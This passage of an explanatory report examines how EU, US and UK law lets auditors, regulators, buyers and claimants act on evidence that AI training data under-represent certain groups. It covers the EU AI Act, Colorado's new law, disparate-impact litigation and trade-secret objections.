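The EU's AI Act has the most direct rule, which covers "high-risk" systems, including those for hiring, credit scoring and police face searches. The European Commission's *Article 10*, the current text of the rule, requires training data to be "sufficiently representative" for the system's intended purpose and to have suitable statistical properties for the groups on whom customers will use the system. Developers must also look for likely biases and gaps in the data.

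Article 10 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum share for any group. A developer could argue that 2% of a very large dataset is enough because the product works well for that group, so a low share inferred by an auditor is weak evidence of a breach by itself. It is much stronger evidence if the product also makes more errors for that group. The developer might blame those errors on badly labelled examples rather than on having too few people from the group, but that defence is risky because Article 10 also requires the data to be as free of errors as possible.

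The rule does not apply yet. It was due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed it in July. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and policing, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. In Regulation 2026/1744, the EU attributes the postponement to delays in technical standards and national enforcement arrangements.

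Many products will remain exempt for longer. A system on the market before the relevant date is covered only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. If retraining counts as a significant change, a company could stay exempt by not retraining a skewed model.

Once the rule applies, regulators can check compliance by examining the data. *Article 74* of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to give the responsible authority full access to their training data when its work requires it. The authority can request source code only after trying tests based on the data and documents, but an audit of representation needs the data, not the code. Article 74 has applied since August 2026, but the rules that define high-risk systems start with the postponed duties, so regulators can do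 little with this power before December 2027.

An outside auditor can complain to a regulator under Article 85 of the AI Act, which is open to anyone with grounds to suspect a breach, including a newspaper. The regulator must take the complaint into account but need not open an investigation. Under the July amendments, public bodies that enforce equality law can also request documents from the AI regulator, which must get them from the company if necessary. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had only grouped counts when it investigated the childcare benefits algorithm, and a body in its position might get much more information through such a request.

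The amendments also make the Commission's AI Office responsible for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. The Office's inspectors can enter premises and copy data, and it can appoint independent experts and auditors. In principle, it could appoint the academics who inferred under-representation to check their finding.

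### Published summaries of training data

Developers of general-purpose models have a separate duty to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires them to choose one of three very broad size ranges for each kind of data. The middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. They must also describe the languages in the data, but they need to give its demographic characteristics only where that information is "readily available", relevant and practicable to give. They do not have to disclose the exact mix of sources.

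A completed summary would therefore probably not reveal a group's share of the data. The Commission hopes the summaries will help companies that build on a model to assess the diversity of its data and avoid discrimination. But a developer that has never counted the groups has nothing readily available to report, which gives developers a reason not to count them.

The list of websites may be more useful. Large developers must name the top 10% of internet domains they collected from, ranked by amount of content. An auditor could check whether any of those sites have text in a minority language. Estimates based on tokenizers were less accurate when the auditor's comparison text came from different sources than the developer's, so the list could improve those estimates too.

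For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for public summaries of training content in January 2026. They found four, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 model, and none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The AI Office could not enforce the duty to publish summaries until August 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to publish them for models released before August 2025. But many of the major developers had released updated models since the duty began, so the later deadline does not fully explain why their summaries were missing.

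Blankvoort and colleagues scored the five documents on up to 242 points. The Swiss model Apertus got 93% for transparency and Phi-4 got 33%. The Phi-4 document answered the template's question about public data by saying only that Microsoft obeys the laws on personal information. Even a high score mainly shows that a developer completed the template well, and the template does not require developers to report each group's share of the data. The developers of Bielik, a Polish model, came closer to what an auditor needs when they used an optional field to mention Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian, two minority languages.

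California's Assembly Bill 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their datasets, including the sources, the approximate size and whether they contain personal information. Developers do not have to disclose what share of the data represents each demographic group. The law also does not cover ordinary face-matching or credit-scoring systems.

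### Discrimination law in the United States

US federal law has no general requirement for representative training data. A claimant can instead rely on disparate-impact law, which can make a practice illegal if it disproportionately harms a protected group, even if nobody intended to discriminate. In an employment case, the claimant first has to show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business. Even if that defense succeeds, the claimant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that would serve the employer's needs but that the employer refuses to adopt.

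The federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact law. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission then moved to close its pending disparate-impact investigations, and in December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its civil rights rules for organisations it funds.

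Congress wrote the employment rule into the Civil Rights Act in 1991, so a president cannot repeal it and workers can still sue. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let applicants across the country proceed together with a claim that Workday's hiring software discriminates by age. But claimants can no longer count on federal investigators to get a company's records for them, which makes evidence from outside audits more valuable.

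States can go further than federal law. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups. Colorado planned a broader duty but dropped it. Its 2024 law would have required developers of AI for important decisions, and organisations that use it, to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Developers would also have had to explain how they had examined their training data for bias. In December 2025, an order by President Trump criticised the Colorado law and told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

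In May 2026 Colorado replaced the 2024 law with *Senate Bill 26-189*, which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Developers must tell their customers which categories of data they trained on, as far as they know, and describe the product's known limitations. A developer might satisfy the first requirement by listing "résumés of past applicants" without giving the applicants' demographics. The information goes to customers, not the public, and developers can protect trade secrets.

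The new law could still help an auditor, because people who are refused a job, a loan or a home with the help of AI can ask for the product's name, version and developer. The auditor can then connect real refusals with the product they tested. A developer that has received a well-documented audit will also find it harder to claim it did not know of the limitation.

Enforcement may be limited. Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce these duties, and the office must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing. The legislature provided $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time post. The attorney general must also adopt rules on notices and human review by 1 January 2027.

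Individuals get no new right to sue, but they can still sue under existing discrimination law. In such a case, the court divides the fault between the developer and its customer, and neither can use a contract to pass on liability for its own discrimination.

### Using the inference in court

A claimant can use the product's decisions to show a disparity, without knowing what was in the training data. Inferring that under-representation caused the disparity is more useful for identifying a less discriminatory alternative, because it suggests training the same product on more representative data.

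The auditor's shadow models can help make this case. Suppose a hiring tool advances 50% of men and 30% of women, an impact ratio of 0.6. Shadow models trained on data with 10% women advance 50% of men and 31% of women. Those trained on equal numbers of men and women advance 50% and 43%, a ratio of 0.86, and predict job performance just as well. The claimant can then argue that balanced data would remove most of the disparity without making the employer's tool less accurate. Naidu's experiment, in which further training on the missing sex greatly reduced a model's accuracy gap, suggests that a company might not have to retrain its model from scratch.

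An employer can reply that it bought the tool and cannot retrain it. The claimant would then need to point to something the employer could do, such as buying a rival product with a smaller gap. The employer can also object that the shadow models only imitate the real product, which might respond differently to new data.

The defendant can most easily challenge the false-alarm rate. Juarez and colleagues' test wrongly flags about 10% of models trained on balanced data, while US courts often look for a result that chance would produce less than about 5% of the time. An auditor can set a stricter threshold, but the test will then miss more models trained on skewed data.

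An alarm is also weak evidence if skewed data are rare. At the detection rates from the warfarin experiment, an alarm makes a shortage more likely than not only if at least 11% of comparable products have data as skewed as a dataset with 10% Asian patients. For a dataset with 20% Asian patients, the threshold is 21%. A claimant would therefore need other evidence that a shortage was plausible.

US judges also consider whether other researchers have tested and accepted a method before letting an expert present it. The defendant could point out that Juarez and colleagues tried their method only on models they had trained themselves, and could question the auditor's guess about the learning algorithm.

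The company has the data that would show whether a group was under-represented. In a US lawsuit, the claimant can ask the court to order the company to hand over that data, under a confidentiality order if necessary. A judge may find the request reasonable based on an inference of under-representation that is too uncertain to prove the case.

European claimants can benefit more directly from a company's silence. In many EU discrimination cases, the burden of proof shifts to the defendant once the claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination. In *Danfoss* (1989), the EU's top court held that an employer with an opaque pay system had to prove the system was fair once statistics showed that women earned less on average. In *Meister* (2012), it held that a rejected applicant had no right to see the employer's file, but that a court could take into account the employer's refusal to disclose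 any information. Neither case involved AI, but a claimant could argue that a company that will not reveal the make-up of its training data should have to explain an error gap.

New EU product liability rules may make it easier to claim for physical injury. The rules, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, cover software and let courts order a company to disclose evidence once a claim is plausible. If a skin cancer detector missed a patient's tumour, the patient might use an audit to show that their claim is plausible. The rules do not provide compensation for discrimination itself, so they would not help a rejected job applicant.

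### What buyers and the public can demand

A buyer can act on evidence that would not satisfy a court. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal for England and Wales held that a police force using live face recognition had broken its legal duty to consider equality, because it had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased. There was no clear evidence that it was, and the supplier had kept its training data secret for commercial reasons. The court found this secrecy understandable but held that it did not release the police from their duty.

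If outside researchers inferred that a product's training data under-represented a group, a public body in England would find it even harder to buy the product without asking questions. The buyer can ask the supplier how many people of each group were in the training data, and reserve the right to have an independent expert check a sample. The contract can also require accuracy figures for each group on the buyer's own cases, and new figures whenever the supplier changes the model. If the supplier refuses to discuss its data, the buyer can still insist on the accuracy figures.

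Businesses that build on someone else's model will have some legal support for demanding information from its supplier. Under the AI Act, the maker of a high-risk system and the company that supplies its model must agree in writing on the information and technical access the maker needs to comply. A firm that builds a hiring tool on a general-purpose model could use this requirement to ask about the training data, although a large supplier may offer only standard terms.

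Public pressure requires the least evidence, and the most useful demand is for the company to publish the group's share of its training data. A wrongly accused company can refute the accusation with that figure, which takes little effort to publish if the company already has it. If the company doesn't know the figure, that is worth reporting too.

### Objections to exposing the training data

Companies argue that the make-up of their data is a trade secret, as the AI company xAI did when it sued in December 2025 to block California's disclosure law. The argument is reasonable for a list of suppliers or the exact proportions of a data mix, which a competitor could copy. It is much weaker for the share of women among the people in the data, which would be of little use to a competitor trying to build the product. US and EU trade secret law also generally allow people to study a product they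 obtained lawfully, unless they agreed not to, so inferring the make-up of the data from the product's answers is not normally theft.

Confidentiality is a more serious concern when the data describe patients. Huang and colleagues' sampling method can estimate how many of a hospital's patients have a mental disorder as well as how many are women. The estimates do not identify anyone, but a clinic that serves a small community may have good reason to hide how common a stigmatised illness is among its patients. Auditors should estimate only the traits they need for the comparison, and should not publish anything they happen to learn about patients' health conditions.

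A hospital can publish each demographic group's share of its patients while revealing little else. If it has 10,000 patients and adds random noise that changes each group's count by 20 people on average, each share changes by about 0.2 percentage points. The published shares are still far more accurate than an outsider's estimates.

Evidence that minorities are under-represented in a dataset can also encourage companies to collect more data about them in harmful ways. In 2019 Google suspended a project to collect face scans from people with darker skin after reports that its contractors had targeted homeless people in Atlanta. Companies may also be tempted to use arrest photographs, because the people in them cannot refuse. A more accurate police face matcher would wrongly flag fewer Black women, but it would also make them easier to track, so some might reasonably prefer that the police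 not use it at all.

An auditor should not assume that the remedy is more data. The developer can sometimes correct bad labels or give more weight to the examples it already has from the under-represented group, and a customer can raise the threshold for a match or stop using the product. If the developer does need new examples, it can pay people who agree to provide them and know what the data are for.

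The choice of reference population will also cause disputes. Suppose a company trains a skin cancer detector on data from dermatology clinics. It could say the data represent the people who see dermatologists. A critic could reply that people with darker skin are scarce in those clinics partly because they have worse access to care, so the data reflect that unequal access.

Article 10 of the AI Act partly settles which reference population to use, because it refers to the people on whom the system is intended to be used. The Act's definition of intended purpose includes what the developer says in advertisements, so a company that promotes a detector for everyone cannot easily claim later that it was meant only for existing patients. But even a dataset with the same mix as the population may contain too few people from a small group for the model to learn from. An auditor should report the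 result for more than one plausible reference population, along with the error rates.

### Inference, disclosure and inspection compared

| | Inference by outsiders | Published summary | Inspection by a regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can show | A severe shortage, with considerable uncertainty | Whatever the developer has to report, which now excludes group shares | The actual shares, if the regulator can tell who belongs to each group |
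| Cooperation needed | None | The developer's | The developer's, which the regulator can compel |
| Products covered | Mainly classifiers that an auditor can imitate | General-purpose and generative models | High-risk systems in the EU, from December 2027 |
| Main weakness | False alarms and missed shortages | Developers report on themselves | Few inspectors, and results that may stay confidential |

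Inspecting the training data gives by far the best evidence of under-representation. Photographs often come without a record of ethnicity, but the regulator does not have to label all of them. If it labels a random sample of 1,000 and finds that 5% show members of a group, the group's true share is probably between 3.8% and 6.5%. By comparison, Juarez and colleagues' test could not reliably distinguish between shares of 30% and 50%.

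Inspectors can visit only a few companies, however, and an outside inference can help them choose. In the earlier example, 200 of 1,000 products have severely skewed data. If a regulator inspects 50 products at random, it will find about ten of the skewed ones. If it inspects 50 flagged by the test, it will find about 34. If only 50 of the 1,000 products are skewed, it will find two or three at random and about 15 among the flagged products. A false alarm here leads to an inspection, not a penalty, so a 10% false-alarm rate is much easier to justify than it would be in court.

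Outsiders are unlikely to test 1,000 products, since each one needs its own shadow models. Regulators will more often receive a complaint about a single product. A gap in error rates between groups is usually a better reason to inspect that product than an inferred shortage of training data from one group, because the gap measures the harm itself. Ceccon and colleagues found that leaving a group out of the training data often did not widen the gap.

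In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025), Raman, Shen and colleagues doubt that developers of general-purpose models can ensure fairness by choosing the right training data, because researchers still know little about how those choices affect a model's many later uses. They propose instead that developers study these effects or disclose enough for outsiders to study them. They also warn that disclosure may not stop harmful practices if the people affected have no means of redress.

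Legislators could make disclosure more useful by requiring developers to publish accuracy for each group, and each group's approximate share of the data where they can measure it lawfully. Publishing the share as a range, such as 5% to 10%, would protect most trade secrets and still reveal a severe shortage. Regulators could check the figures against random samples, which would discourage developers from inventing them. The public would also need to learn the outcome. EU regulators must generally keep a company's data confidential, but when the AI Office finds a breach in a system it supervises, it must publish the company's name and the main content of its decision.
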